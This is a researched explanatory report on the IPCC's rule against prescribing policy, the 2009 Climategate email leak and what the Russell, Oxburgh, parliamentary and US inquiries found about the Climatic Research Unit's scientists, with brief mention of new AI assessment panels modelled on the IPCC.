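# The Climategate inquiries, the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy, and AI risk assessments built on the IPCC model

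## What the IPCC does and what its rule on policy says

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for governments. In an assessment, appointed experts judge the existing research on a question without doing new research of their own. IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement of the past three decades, as Reuters noted in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), and international courts have cited them. Because the reports are so influential, people who stand to lose by a climate policy have an obvious reason to attack the science behind it, and sometimes the scientists. The IPCC has a rule meant to let scientists advise on a contested risk without becoming a party to the dispute. IPCC authors can inform a decision on policy, but they should not tell governments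 which decision to take.

The rule came under strain after November 2009, when unknown people published online a large collection of emails from the Climatic Research Unit of the University of East Anglia, some of whose scientists had written for the IPCC. The affair became known as Climategate, and about a dozen official and university bodies examined the scientists' conduct or the IPCC's procedures. Two newer groups of experts have since promised, much as the IPCC does, to inform governments about AI without recommending policies. One writes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI (systems that can do a wide range of tasks) led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members were appointed by the UN General Assembly. The IPCC has worked under its rule since at least 1998, but the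 AI groups have had little time to find out how well such a promise holds up when the science is attacked.

### Governments as members, scientists as authors

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments (IPCC, 2024). Their representatives meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme, and the scope and outline of each report. They also elect a Bureau of scientists, 34 at the latest count, who guide the scientific work through an assessment cycle of five to seven years. The United States, until then the IPCC's biggest funder, announced its withdrawal in a White House memorandum of 7 January 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026).

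The founders could have chosen a committee of independent scientists instead of an intergovernmental body. *Origin and Design*, a history of the IPCC's founding, describes their choice as a trade. Policymakers gained a direct way to influence the work, which might undermine its scientific authority, and scientists gained direct access to governments. Presumably a government also finds it harder to disown a report when its own delegates were present as it was made.

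Scientists write the IPCC's reports. Governments and observer organisations (non-profit bodies that the Panel admits to its sessions) nominate candidates, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects among them for expertise, while also weighing region, gender, scientific viewpoint and previous IPCC experience. A chapter usually has two Coordinating Lead Authors, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They and the Lead Authors are responsible for the chapter's text, and can ask Contributing Authors for particular passages, graphs or data. The IPCC pays none of them a salary. Kenya, India and other countries have complained that researchers from poorer countries struggle to take time off from their regular jobs for unpaid IPCC work, though just over half of the lead authors and editors for the next assessment come from developing economies or economies in transition.

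The authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. Each group produces its own volume, and a shorter Synthesis Report combines their findings. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their emissions.

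Working Group III matters most for the rule on policy because its early work gave the IPCC something like an advisory role, which the IPCC gave up when another body could take it on. The group's volume of the first assessment, in 1990, was titled *The IPCC Response Strategies* and was meant to assess what governments might do. Governments then set up a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty. *Reports*, Livingston's chapter on how the IPCC makes its publications, dates that committee to 1991 and explains that it took over the task of dealing with policy responses. The chapter quotes an earlier study by Skodvin, which says the IPCC could now "withdraw from the (explicit) advisory function". By 1995 the same working group was publishing on the "economic and social dimensions" of climate change.

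### From outline to publication

Work on a report begins with a scoping stage, in which experts draft an outline. The Panel then approves the outline in plenary. Livingston points out that early agreement on the outline is thought to make governments more likely to accept the finished report. Nominations open and the author teams form only after the outline is approved.

The authors read the literature, most of it from peer-reviewed journals, with some "grey literature" such as reports by agencies or campaign groups. They then write a First Order Draft, which goes out to expert reviewers. Experts and governments both review the Second Order Draft, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, a digest of around 30 pages. The authors have to take account of all the comments, and each chapter has at least two Review Editors, who check that every substantive objection gets proper consideration.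 Throughout, the authors use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for how confident they are in a finding.

Governments receive the summary again before the final plenary, where they approve it line by line with the authors present. They only "accept" the underlying chapters, which means they regard the text as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject but have not negotiated its wording. Negotiating every sentence of the chapters would hardly be practical, since Working Group I's volume grew from around 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021.

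When the IPCC cannot reach consensus, its procedures put differing views on science, technology or economics in the report itself, as appropriate, and differing views on policy in the record of the meeting. A government's objection to a finding can therefore appear in the assessment only if the government frames it as a scientific, technical or economic one.

Governments influence both the beginning and the end of this process, and at the beginning they can make very specific requests. At the Paris climate conference of 2015 they asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. According to Livingston, the request surprised scientists, and in earlier cycles the topic had seemed either scientifically uninteresting or "too policy relevant". There was also too little research to assess. The IPCC does no research itself, so it called for new studies and set a cut-off date for their publication.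 The report appeared in 2018.

### The wording of the rule

The rule exists in two forms, one a provision that binds the organisation and the other a description for the public.

The binding form of the rule is in the second paragraph of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the organisation's basic procedural text, which the IPCC (1998) approved in Vienna on 1 October 1998. Reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although authors may have to discuss "objectively" the science, technology and economics that bear on a particular policy. Authors may therefore discuss a carbon tax, for example, and estimate its cost and how far it would cut emissions. The sentence was unchanged in IPCC (2013), after four rounds of amendments to the Principles.

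The public wording has changed more. In December 2008 the IPCC's "About" page described its information as "policy-relevant but policy neutral", with no mention of prescription. On 2 February 2010, less than three months after the emails came out, the IPCC (2010) issued a statement on its procedures that gave the goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. The version that people usually quote combines the two. The IPCC's *Organization* page describes the body's work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The surviving copy of the page is undated, but it cites a World Meteorological Organization rule of 2012, so it dates from that year or later. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a chapter on the history of the phrase, credits this wording to an IPCC text of 2013.

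On the same page, the formula appears as the conclusion of a short argument. By endorsing the reports, governments "acknowledge the authority of their scientific content", and the work is "therefore" relevant, neutral and never prescriptive. This inference is weaker than it looks. Nearly every government in the world endorses the reports, and each can object to text biased against it, so a crude bias would have trouble getting through. But governments can also agree on a biased text if they all share the bias or if the objectors get tired.

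The word "neutral" no longer appears in some of the IPCC's public language. Its January 2024 fact sheet, which omits the word, describes the assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive" and explains that they "do not tell policymakers what actions to take". The omission is not enough to show that the IPCC's doctrine has changed. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, still spoke of "neutral" assessments when the IPCC (2026) opened its plenary in Bangkok in March, and the governments there postponed their review of the Principles to later sessions.

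### Relevant, neutral, prescriptive

Including or omitting "neutral" makes a difference because the three adjectives restrict authors in different ways. The following sentences illustrate this by stating one piece of climate science in several forms. They do not come from an IPCC report. They concern the goal of limiting warming to 2°C, which was common among politicians and modellers well before 2015.

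- *In most published scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, global emissions fall steeply by the middle of the century.*
- *If the aim is to keep warming below 2°C, then global emissions need to fall steeply by the middle of the century.*
- *Governments should cut global emissions steeply by the middle of the century.*

The sentence about scenarios is a neutral finding. A reader can check it against the scenarios, and someone who thinks 2°C is a foolish target can accept it. The conditional sentence introduces a goal but leaves readers to decide whether to hold it. It also claims slightly more than the finding does, since "need to" suggests that no workable path exists outside the published scenarios. The sentence with "should" is a prescription. It follows from the conditional only if one adds that governments ought to keep warming below 2°C and that doing so is worth what it costs. Climate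 models can inform that judgement but can't settle it, because it depends on how much people care about future harm, present poverty and who pays.

All of these sentences are policy-relevant, because a minister who has to set an emissions target would want to know about the subject of each. A ban on prescription excludes only the sentence with "should". Neutrality is a stricter requirement, and it is hard to judge one sentence at a time. Suppose a report consisted entirely of conditionals that began with the aim of staying below 2°C, and left out other aims, such as staying below 3°C or bringing cheap energy to poor countries quickly. It would never use the word "should", but it would still favour one policy. Similarly, authors who describe only the routes to 2°C that rely on capturing carbon recommend nothing, but they leave a government with a short list of options. A report can therefore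 be "never policy-prescriptive" without being "policy-neutral", so the 2024 fact sheet commits the IPCC to less than the 2013 formula did. Scholars disagree on whether anyone could meet the 2013 standard.

Some governments now argue that even a publication date can favour a policy. The scientists who chair the working groups have proposed finishing all three volumes of the seventh assessment by September 2028, in time for the UN climate talks that November, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. India, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya want more time and say this is mainly so that scientists from less-resourced countries can contribute properly. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry answered that tying the assessment to the negotiations could help "advance a predetermined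 climate policy agenda".

The Principles give the ministry only limited support. Their neutrality clause covers how the reports treat policy and does not mention timing, while the paragraph before it commits the IPCC to actions "in support of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change process", the negotiation at issue. But the text does not oblige the Panel to meet a particular summit's deadline, and the complaint that scientists in poorer countries are overstretched has merit whoever makes it. On 4 December 2026 the governments agreed a budget for the following year but again put off a decision on the timetable, as Down To Earth reported in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

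## The 2009 emails: four allegations and what was found on each

The emails began appearing online on 17 November 2009, about three weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen. They came from a backup server at the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a group of around 16 people that uses thermometer readings to compile a record of land temperatures since 1850 and tree rings to estimate the temperatures of earlier centuries. Phil Jones, the unit's director, and Keith Briffa, its tree-ring specialist, had helped write the IPCC's 2007 assessment, so anyone who doubted CRU after reading the emails had a reason to doubt the IPCC too. People at Copenhagen often brought up the affair.

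Norfolk police closed their investigation in July 2012 without a suspect. The Computer Misuse Act sets a three-year limit on prosecutions, and the force saw no realistic prospect of finding the culprit in that time, according to BBC News' *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry*. The detectives concluded that someone had attacked CRU's files remotely, and The Independent quoted them calling the operation "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated". They found no evidence that anyone at the university took part, according to the police statement in Lab Manager's *Police close investigation into hacked CRU emails*.

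The university meanwhile asked Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, to examine how its scientists had behaved. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) is still the fullest account of what lay behind the emails, though critics such as Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, consider the inquiries hurried and the panels unbalanced. The panel counted 1,073 emails from between 1996 and 2009. The released files made up less than 0.3 per cent of what the server held, and whoever chose them presumably wanted to embarrass CRU. The panel gave up trying to find out what the rest contained because the job was too big and the police still had the server.

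Because the emails were such a one-sided sample, the panel treated them as leads and looked for other evidence of what the scientists had done. It explicitly gave no opinion on whether their science was right. Four of the allegations it examined shaped the affair most.

### "Hide the decline"

On 16 November 1999 Jones told colleagues that he had "just completed Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps" to several temperature series, from 1981 onwards for most of them "and from 1961 for Keith's to hide the decline". Mike is Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who had published a reconstruction of past temperatures in *Nature* the year before, and Keith is Briffa. The decline was in the density of the wood in some northern trees. Thermometers showed no fall in global temperature, but in 2009 many people took the sentence as an admission that scientists had hidden one.

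Scientists use trees as a proxy record, meaning natural evidence of temperatures before about 1850, when there were few thermometers. In cold places, trees usually form wider rings in warm summers than in cool ones, with denser wood at the outer edge. Researchers take cores from many trees, measure the rings, correct for the effect of a tree's age on its growth, and average the results into a regional index. They then compare the index with thermometer readings for the years that have both. In the simplest case they fit a straight line, T = a + bx, where T is the measured temperature in a given year, x is the tree-ring index for that year, and a and b are constants. To estimate T for a year without thermometer readings, they put that year's x into the same equation.

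This works only if trees responded to warmth in the distant past as they did in the years used to fit the equation. Some northern series, including Briffa's, matched thermometer readings well until about 1960. After that, measured temperatures rose while the wood became less dense, so the equation gave a cooling that had not happened. Researchers call this divergence. It doesn't occur in every series, and in 2010 nobody fully understood the cause. Possible causes include drought stress in hotter summers and reduced sunlight from air pollution.

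The cause of the divergence matters for claims about past temperatures. If warmth itself is the cause, tree rings could also have under-recorded the warm spell that Europe and perhaps other regions had around a thousand years ago, making the present look more unusual than it is. If the cause is modern pollution, the older rings are probably reliable. Either way, readers need to know about the divergence to judge how far to trust a tree-ring reconstruction.

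Jones supplied the graph of the past thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures that appeared on the cover of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) annual climate statement for 1999. He cut Briffa's series off at 1960, which removed the decline, and joined thermometer readings to it from 1961. He also added thermometer readings to the other series from 1981. Readers could not tell from the cover where the thermometer readings began.

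Jones told the panel that "trick" meant only a good way of dealing with a problem. He also argued that leaving out the anomalous data was justified if the aim was to show the most likely course of temperature. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who ran the critical website Climate Audit, called the trick "merely the deletion of inconvenient data". Jones has a point, since thermometers are plainly better evidence than trees for the years after 1960. But a graph like this also affects how far readers trust the trees as a record of temperature. When the proxy lines run smoothly up into the modern warming, the proxies look reliable, and the data that Jones cut were the best evidence that one of them was not.

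Russell and colleagues judged the figure misleading because Jones had ended a reconstruction early and joined it to thermometer data without making this plain in the graph, the caption or the text. They did not object to either step in principle. The caption listed "long instrumental records" among the sources, so an attentive reader could work out that thermometer data was used somewhere in the figure, but not that one series ended in 1960. The panel did not find that Jones had set out to deceive.

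The panel gave the figure's later "iconic significance" as a reason for its verdict, and noted that the IPCC had used a similar figure in 2001. Gavin and Mike (Mann himself) disputed this on RealClimate, a website that defends mainstream climate science. They agreed that the caption should have been clearer, but said that as far as they knew nobody had discussed the cover on any blog before November 2009. They seem to be right about the cover's obscurity, but this doesn't affect the main finding, because a graph that conceals a join misleads the people who look at it. However, a frontispiece that the WMO's own text hardly discussed is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind about climate policy.

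The panel found nothing misleading in the IPCC's 2007 report, which had far more readers. The report's chapter on past climates showed 12 reconstructions together, with uncertainty bands, and discussed divergence in the text. Critics had focused on CRU's Yamal series, which was based on trees from a Siberian peninsula and included few trees for its most recent years. Only four of the 12 reconstructions used it, or five on a disputed count. The panel did say that CRU should have made sure the Russian owners of the raw data archived it sooner.

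The panel also criticised how the 2007 report used the IPCC's calibrated language. The report called the late twentieth century "likely" the warmest half-century in at least 1,300 years, which under the IPCC's definition means a probability above 66 per cent. As far as the panel knew, nobody had derived that figure from a formal statistical test. It was the authors' judgement, and the panel suggested using a more rigorous method in future.

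Briffa, a member of the accused group, seems to have been less certain than the graphs suggested, and his emails show him resisting pressure to simplify. *Climategate report* (Orlowski, 2010), a critical article in *The Register*, quotes an email in which he mentioned "pressure to present a nice tidy story" about unprecedented warming. He added that he did not think it wise for the IPCC chapter to ignore the problem with recent tree rings, and he thought that recent warmth "was probably matched about 1000 years ago". In a 2003 email that Russell and colleagues reproduce, he leaned towards the view that recent warmth was likely unprecedented, but wanted to find out how certain that was.

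### Keeping papers out of the IPCC report

In July 2004 Jones told Mann that a new paper by "MM" was "just garbage" and that he couldn't see either that paper or another he had mentioned getting into the next IPCC report. He and Kevin Trenberth, who were jointly leading the chapter on observed temperatures, would "keep them out somehow", he wrote, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!"

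MM were the economist Ross McKitrick and the climatologist Patrick Michaels. They argued in their paper that much of the warming in CRU's land record came from economic development around the weather stations, since towns are warmer than fields, and that CRU had not corrected for it properly. They calculated that removing the effect would cut the late twentieth-century trend on land from 0.27°C a decade to 0.11°C, and possibly to 0.06°C. Jones thought the paper was obviously wrong because a land trend that low would no longer fit the ocean and satellite records.

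At first he seemed to be getting his way. The paper was missing from the chapter's first draft in August 2005 and from its second in March 2006. When an expert reviewer, Vincent Gray, complained that the chapter's authors could not just ignore it, they replied, "References are plentiful. Those of value are cited." But after further objections, including one from McKitrick, they decided at their last meeting, in Bergen, to discuss the paper along with a newer one by de Laat and Maurellis that reached a similar conclusion. In the published report, they cited both papers but argued against them. They wrote that the regions that developed most were also the ones that changes in atmospheric circulation had warmed most, so the link between warming and development "ceases to be statistically significant".

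Russell and colleagues therefore had to ask who had made these decisions. Jones told them that another author had led on the section and that the whole team had agreed on the text. Sir Brian Hoskins, one of the chapter's Review Editors, said that the team settled each draft in plenary, where Jones was one voice among many. He found it inconceivable that the team would not have considered a paper with such large claims. The panel concluded that Jones was not biased and had not improperly excluded anything.

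That conclusion is well supported for the final report, which contains the papers, but less so for the drafts. IPCC procedures told lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", starting with the first draft, but the authors included these views only after reviewers protested. The panel admitted that the team might have rejected the paper "too easily" but called this speculation for lack of better evidence. The review process worked here, in that outsiders objected and the authors had to respond, but this does not show that Jones's email was an idle remark.

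McKitrick went further and alleged that the sentence about statistical significance was invented, since his own paper had found a significant link (p = 0.002) and the chapter cited no test that removed it. The panel answered that scientists who disagreed with him had made the same argument about atmospheric circulation consistently for six years, so nobody had made it up for the chapter. Orlowski objects that this compares the accused academics' work with their own earlier work. That is not quite fair, because Jones was an author of only one of the four papers the panel listed on that side. But a consistent argument doesn't show that the link loses its significance, and the panel pointed to no calculation that does. It also did not try to say which side was right.

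A similar allegation against Briffa concerned the "hockey stick", the nickname for Mann's graph, which shows fairly flat temperatures for centuries and then a sharp rise. McIntyre and McKitrick had reported in 2003 that they couldn't reproduce it. Briffa's chapter answered them with a paper by Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, who said they could. The US government's reviewer pointed out that a journal had only provisionally accepted this paper by the IPCC's deadline in December 2005 and demanded its removal, but Briffa and his co-authors refused.

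Briffa then sent the reviewers' comments in confidence to Wahl, who had no official role in the review, and asked for advice. He wrote that he was worried that "I am not as objective as perhaps I should be". John Mitchell, a Review Editor for that chapter, called the email "problematic". He thought the request for advice was probably honest, but that the repeated pleas for secrecy implied Briffa knew it might be improper. Still, no IPCC rule forbade authors to consult a colleague, and the procedures allowed unpublished sources if the authors could justify them. The panel accepted that Briffa had wanted an up-to-date and fair account. The panel was arguably generous, since Briffa had asked Wahl to help judge criticisms of Wahl's own paper.

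Outside the IPCC, Jones had also threatened to have nothing more to do with the journal *Climate Research* until it got rid of a "troublesome editor". The editor had accepted a paper by Soon and Baliunas that challenged the hockey stick. The panel thought the strong reaction was understandable and not undue pressure, partly because the journal's publisher had admitted the paper needed revision before publication.

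### The temperature record

The allegation that could have most damaged climate science was that CRU had fabricated recent warming by adjusting thermometer data, then withheld the data so that nobody could check. Russell and colleagues tested this by trying to produce their own temperature record.

The panel downloaded station readings from two public collections in the United States, the Global Historical Climatology Network and the archive of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. As a further test of access, it got readings directly from the Japanese weather service. For each station it calculated an average over a reference period, which in CRU's record is 1961 to 1990, and then the difference between each reading and that average, called an anomaly. Anomalies make it possible to compare a mountain station with a coastal one, because each station's readings are measured against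 its own average. The panel averaged the anomalies within boxes of five degrees of latitude by five of longitude, combined the boxes into a global series, and smoothed the result over five years. It used every station with enough data to calculate an average and made no adjustments of its own.

The panel did this three times: with the Network's raw data, with the Network's adjusted data, and with the raw data from the other archive. All three results agreed very well with CRU's. The panel wrote the few hundred lines of computer code in less than two days and needed nothing from CRU. CRU had adjusted the readings of only 298 of the 4,138 stations in its latest version, and the panel was satisfied that this had no significant effect on the global trend.

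This rules out the accusation as critics had put it. CRU could not have withheld data that anyone could download, and its adjustments could not have created the warming, because the warming appears without them. To fake the trend, CRU would have had to corrupt the American archives as well, or collude with the other groups that had found the same warming.

The panel's test answered the charge of fraud, but it could not show that the thermometer readings accurately represented the climate. The archives overlap heavily, so an error in the original readings would appear in every line on the panel's graph. If growing towns had warmed the stations, as McKitrick and Michaels claimed, all the lines would have risen together. The panel acknowledged this, made no statement on whether any of the records represented global temperature correctly, and left the effect of towns and the fall in the number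 of stations after 1991 to scientific debate.

One case about towns involved a charge of fraud. A 1990 paper by Jones and others used Chinese weather stations described as having few, if any, changes in location. In 2007 Douglas Keenan alleged that Jones's co-author Wei-Chyung Wang had fabricated this claim. Wang's university, the State University of New York at Albany, investigated and rejected the allegation. Jones later told *Nature* that the stations "probably did move" and that losing the records was not best practice. By then he had published a new analysis, which found that the stations' precise positions did not affect the result.

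CRU did fail to promptly hand over the list of stations it had used, which a researcher needed to reproduce its analysis exactly. It had listed all 3,276 stations in its 1986 version, but not the thousand or so it added later. Someone formally asked for the list in January 2007. The university replied that the raw data were publicly available, which was true but did not answer the request. The applicant wrote back in April that he was "only asking for a list of the stations". He got it in October, after an appeal and another reminder.

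Russell and colleagues called CRU's behaviour "unhelpful and defensive" and said that it should have published the list from the start. Jones had shown his attitude when he told someone who asked for data that "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it", which is what checking involves. The panel wanted scientists to release data and code at the same time as their results. It did not fully do so itself, since the website of the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010) dates the release of example code for the temperature test to 26 October, more than three months after the report.

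### Requests for information and deleted emails

Since 1 January 2005, the Freedom of Information Act has given anyone the right to request information held by a British public body, including a university. The Environmental Information Regulations, which took effect the same day, give a similar right to environmental information. In either case the body must help the applicant, normally has 20 working days to reply, and needs a good reason to refuse. The Act also makes it an offence to destroy requested information to prevent its release.

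Jones disliked the Act almost from the start. In January 2005 he advised a colleague not to tell anybody about it. In February he wrote to Mann about McIntyre and McKitrick, who wanted CRU's station data. If they ever heard of the Act, he said, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". For the next two years CRU handled requests informally, and the university logged none.

Later requests sought more than data. David Holland, a British critic of the IPCC, wanted to know how the panel had decided on changes to the text of its 2007 report, the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4). On 29 May 2008 Jones wrote to Mann: "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" Jones said that Keith Briffa would do the same, and that he wanted Wahl and Ammann to do so too. That December he told another colleague that he had "deleted loads of emails" two months earlier. A week later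 he mentioned that the university's information officer had warned him against deleting emails, except in the normal course of keeping them manageable.

Jones believed that national law did not apply to the IPCC because it was an international organisation, and claimed that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, had told him so. In 2010, answering a question about data, the regulator advised the panel that the Act's application depends on whether a public body holds the information, regardless of where it came from. On that reading, an email about the IPCC on a university server is in principle open to a request.

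Russell and colleagues found "clear incitement to delete e-mails" but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information after a request for it. Deleting information can be a criminal offence only if someone has requested it. The Information Commissioner's Office had already taken a harsher view. In January 2010 its deputy commissioner, Graham Smith, said that the university had not dealt with Holland's requests, made in 2007 and 2008, as the law required. He also said that a prosecution had to begin within six months of an offence. The emails came to light about 18 months after Jones had asked for the deletions, so it was too late to bring a case, and no court ever decided whether anyone at CRU had broken the law. Given the dates of Holland's requests, the panel's finding that no deletion followed a request seems at best unproven. The panel thought that many of the deleted emails had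 probably survived on the backup server and were among those made public in 2009.

The scientists had some cause for complaint. CRU received only seven formal requests between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009, then about 60 in five days from 24 July 2009. Most of the 60 asked for confidentiality agreements covering the station data. Somebody had evidently circulated a template, because one request still contained the instruction to "insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested". A small unit can't easily handle that many requests, and it's understandable that Gavin and Mike described many requesters as acting in obvious bad faith. But the panel held that CRU had helped provoke the campaign by responding unhelpfully to earlier, quite reasonable requests.

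The university shared the blame. Its information officer lacked the standing to overrule senior professors, and the appeals process did little to challenge what they said. Jones claimed in an email that it took a couple of half-hour sessions, and a look at the Climate Audit website, to talk the university's information staff out of insisting on compliance. The officer denied this when the panel interviewed him. Russell and colleagues nonetheless described an "ethos of minimal compliance (and at times non-compliance)" at CRU, and told the university's leaders to take responsibility for complying with the law themselves.

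### Honest but not open

The panel cleared the scientists of the most serious charges. It wrote that their "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt" and found no behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions. Its evidence is strongest on the thermometer record, which it rebuilt itself. For the tree rings and the disputed IPCC chapters, it relied on the published literature, the records of the IPCC's review, and what the people involved and the Review Editors told it. Because the panel had declined to judge the science, it could say only that the emails gave no reason to reject the IPCC's conclusions, not that they were correct.

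The panel criticised labelling and openness. It said Jones should have told the WMO's readers where he had cut one series and joined it to another, and that CRU and the university had shown "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". Neither fault changed a temperature estimate, but both kept other people from seeing how the scientists had reached theirs. The secrecy also did little to help CRU, because the station list it held back for most of 2007 would have let its critics check a result that the panel confirmed within days without the list.

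## How the inquiries were run and what critics say of them

The University of East Anglia appointed Russell's panel, which cleared the university's scientists of dishonesty, and many critics of that finding objected first to the university's role in choosing the panel. At least seven bodies, including Russell's panel, looked into the emails. Universities set up three of these seven inquiries, MPs ran one, and US federal officials ran the other three.

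The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) gives the fullest account of how the British inquiries came about. The MPs held their own inquiry and also checked the plans for the two that the university had commissioned. *The Climategate Inquiries* (Montford, 2010) is the most thorough attack on the inquiries. Montford, a blogger who had already written a book against the hockey stick graph, examined the three British inquiries and Penn State University's, and concluded that none had shown "a serious concern for the truth". His publisher was the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank whose chairman, the former chancellor Lord Lawson, opposed most climate policy.

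| Inquiry | Who appointed it | Remit | Members | Evidence | Length and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | The committee itself | What the emails meant for the integrity of research; whether Russell's terms were adequate; whether two other temperature records were independent of CRU's | 14 MPs, five of them at the meeting that adopted the report | 58 written submissions; one hearing | 59 pages; 31 March 2010 |
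| Oxburgh panel | University of East Anglia, with advice from the Royal Society | CRU's published research; in practice, whether CRU had done it honestly | Lord Oxburgh and six other scientists | Eleven CRU papers; conversations with CRU staff | Five pages; 14 April 2010 |
| Russell and colleagues | University of East Anglia | CRU's handling of data, peer review, information requests and security | A former civil servant, a geologist, a physicist, an oil company's head of research and an IT adviser | About 100 submissions; interviews with university staff and two IPCC Review Editors; its own temperature test | About 160 pages; July 2010 |
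| Penn State University | The university itself | Whether Mann had falsified data, deleted emails, misused confidential information or broken with accepted practice | Three administrators, then five professors from other departments | Emails; interviews with Mann and outside scientists | Two stages, ending in summer 2010 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The agency itself, in answer to ten petitions | Whether to reopen its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health | Agency staff | The petitions, the emails and published research | Three volumes; July 2010 |
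| Commerce Department's inspector general | The inspector general, at a senator's request | Whether the emails showed misconduct at the US weather and climate agency, NOAA | The inspector general's staff | Emails; NOAA records and interviews | Nine months; February 2011 |
| National Science Foundation's inspector general | The inspector general | Whether Mann had committed misconduct in research that the foundation paid for | The inspector general's staff | Penn State's files; interviews with Mann, his critics and other experts | A short memorandum; August 2011 |

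### The university as client

Universities normally investigate complaints against their own staff, as East Anglia did, but its position was awkward because its leaders had already commented publicly on the case. On 24 November 2009, a week after the emails appeared, Trevor Davies, the pro-vice-chancellor for research, announced that the university would not accept Jones's resignation and that nothing in the material cast doubt on the quality of CRU's publications. Nine days later the university named Russell as head of its review. When Russell first met Jones and Briffa, on 18 December, Davies took part in both meetings and a university administrator took the notes.

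Orlowski described the outcome as a university enquiring into "the conduct of its own staff" and clearing the way for them to carry on. But Russell could amend his terms of reference and choose his own team, and he assured the MPs that the university had "not interfered at all". They accepted this, though they advised him not to show the university his conclusions before publication. His report is better evidence of his independence than his assurance. A panel eager to please the university would hardly have written of a "clear incitement" to delete emails, or said that the vice-chancellor was ultimately responsible for obeying information law.

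The choice of members did more damage. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned on the day the panel launched, after critics found a radio interview in which he seemed to side with the scientists. Critics then turned to Geoffrey Boulton, a geologist who had worked at East Anglia from 1968 to 1986 and openly said that human activity was helping to warm the earth. According to the Independent Climate Change Email Review's *About the review*, no member had any links to CRU. Benny Peiser, the director of Lawson's foundation, called Boulton's position a conflict of interest. Boulton replied that he had not had professional contact with the university since 1986, and Russell said that nobody with the right experience could have avoided forming an opinion on climate change.

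Russell was right about opinions, and a BP executive is unlikely to conspire in favour of climate science. But Russell could surely have found a geologist who had never worked at East Anglia. Boulton's old job there probably did not sway him, but he interviewed both IPCC Review Editors and helped to question Jones and Briffa, often on points where the panel had to decide whom to believe. Nobody needs to trust the panel on the thermometer record, because any competent programmer can repeat its test with public data.

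### Eleven papers

In March 2010 the vice-chancellor, Edward Acton, told the MPs that another panel would "reassess the science and make sure there is nothing wrong". Relying on this assurance, the MPs left it to this panel to determine whether CRU's work was "soundly built", and even whether the consensus on climate change still held. Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, chaired the panel, and critics also objected to his positions in the wind power and carbon capture industries. His group spent a few days in Norwich, read eleven of CRU's papers and talked to the people who wrote them. It found no deliberate malpractice but did not say whether CRU's results were right. It was surprised that CRU did so much statistical work without close help from professional statisticians.

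Montford says that the university had told Oxburgh to look only at the scientists' conduct, whatever it had told Parliament. Oxburgh's group said the papers were chosen on the advice of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but Montford says that the university chose them and that Jones apparently approved the list. The MPs' account is closer to Montford's. According to the MPs, the university suggested papers "in consultation with the Royal Society" from the research it had described in its evidence to Parliament.

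The panel could ask for other material, and an outsider might well have picked many of the same papers, since they included some of CRU's best-known work. But letting the people under suspicion choose the sample is a poor way to look for wrongdoing, and Montford complains that this sample avoided most of the work that critics had attacked.

Eleven papers would have been too few to support much of a conclusion even if they had been chosen neutrally. If one CRU paper in 20 was dishonest, the chance that eleven picked at random would include no dishonest ones is about 57 per cent (0.95^11). Yet Oxburgh's group wrote that it would probably have detected any malpractice at CRU. Its members presumably learned something about the scientists' habits by interviewing them, but Montford says that they kept no records of the interviews, so nobody else can judge how thorough they were.

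This criticism weakens Oxburgh's finding. Russell's report, and the agreement between CRU's temperature record and those of other groups, provide far more evidence of CRU's honesty than Oxburgh's five pages.

### The science as a whole

The MPs would have preferred a wider inquiry into the science of global warming, but with a general election weeks away, they had time for only one hearing. They left the science to Oxburgh's group, but it judged conduct instead. Russell's panel also declined to judge the science, saying that only "the normal processes of scientific debate" could do so. Of the seven bodies, only the EPA answered broad objections to climate science, and it did so to defend its own finding. The MPs had rightly warned that gaps between the university's two inquiries could undermine the whole process.

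The MPs also dealt too hastily with "hide the decline". They took the phrase as shorthand for "discarding data known to be erroneous", found no case of dishonesty to answer, and expected Oxburgh's panel to look into the matter. Russell's panel did not accuse Jones of dishonesty either, but the MPs' explanation had missed the unmarked join that made the graph misleading.

Lord Turnbull, a former head of the civil service, wrote the foreword to Montford's report and asked Parliament to arrange a fundamental review of the science. An inquiry set up because of some emails would be an odd choice for that task. The IPCC needs hundreds of authors and several years to review the science, and a small panel could hardly do it better in a few months. The MPs did something more practical. They compared CRU's temperature results with those of other groups and found that they agreed. This comparison tests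 only the thermometer record, but most of the fraud charge was about that record.

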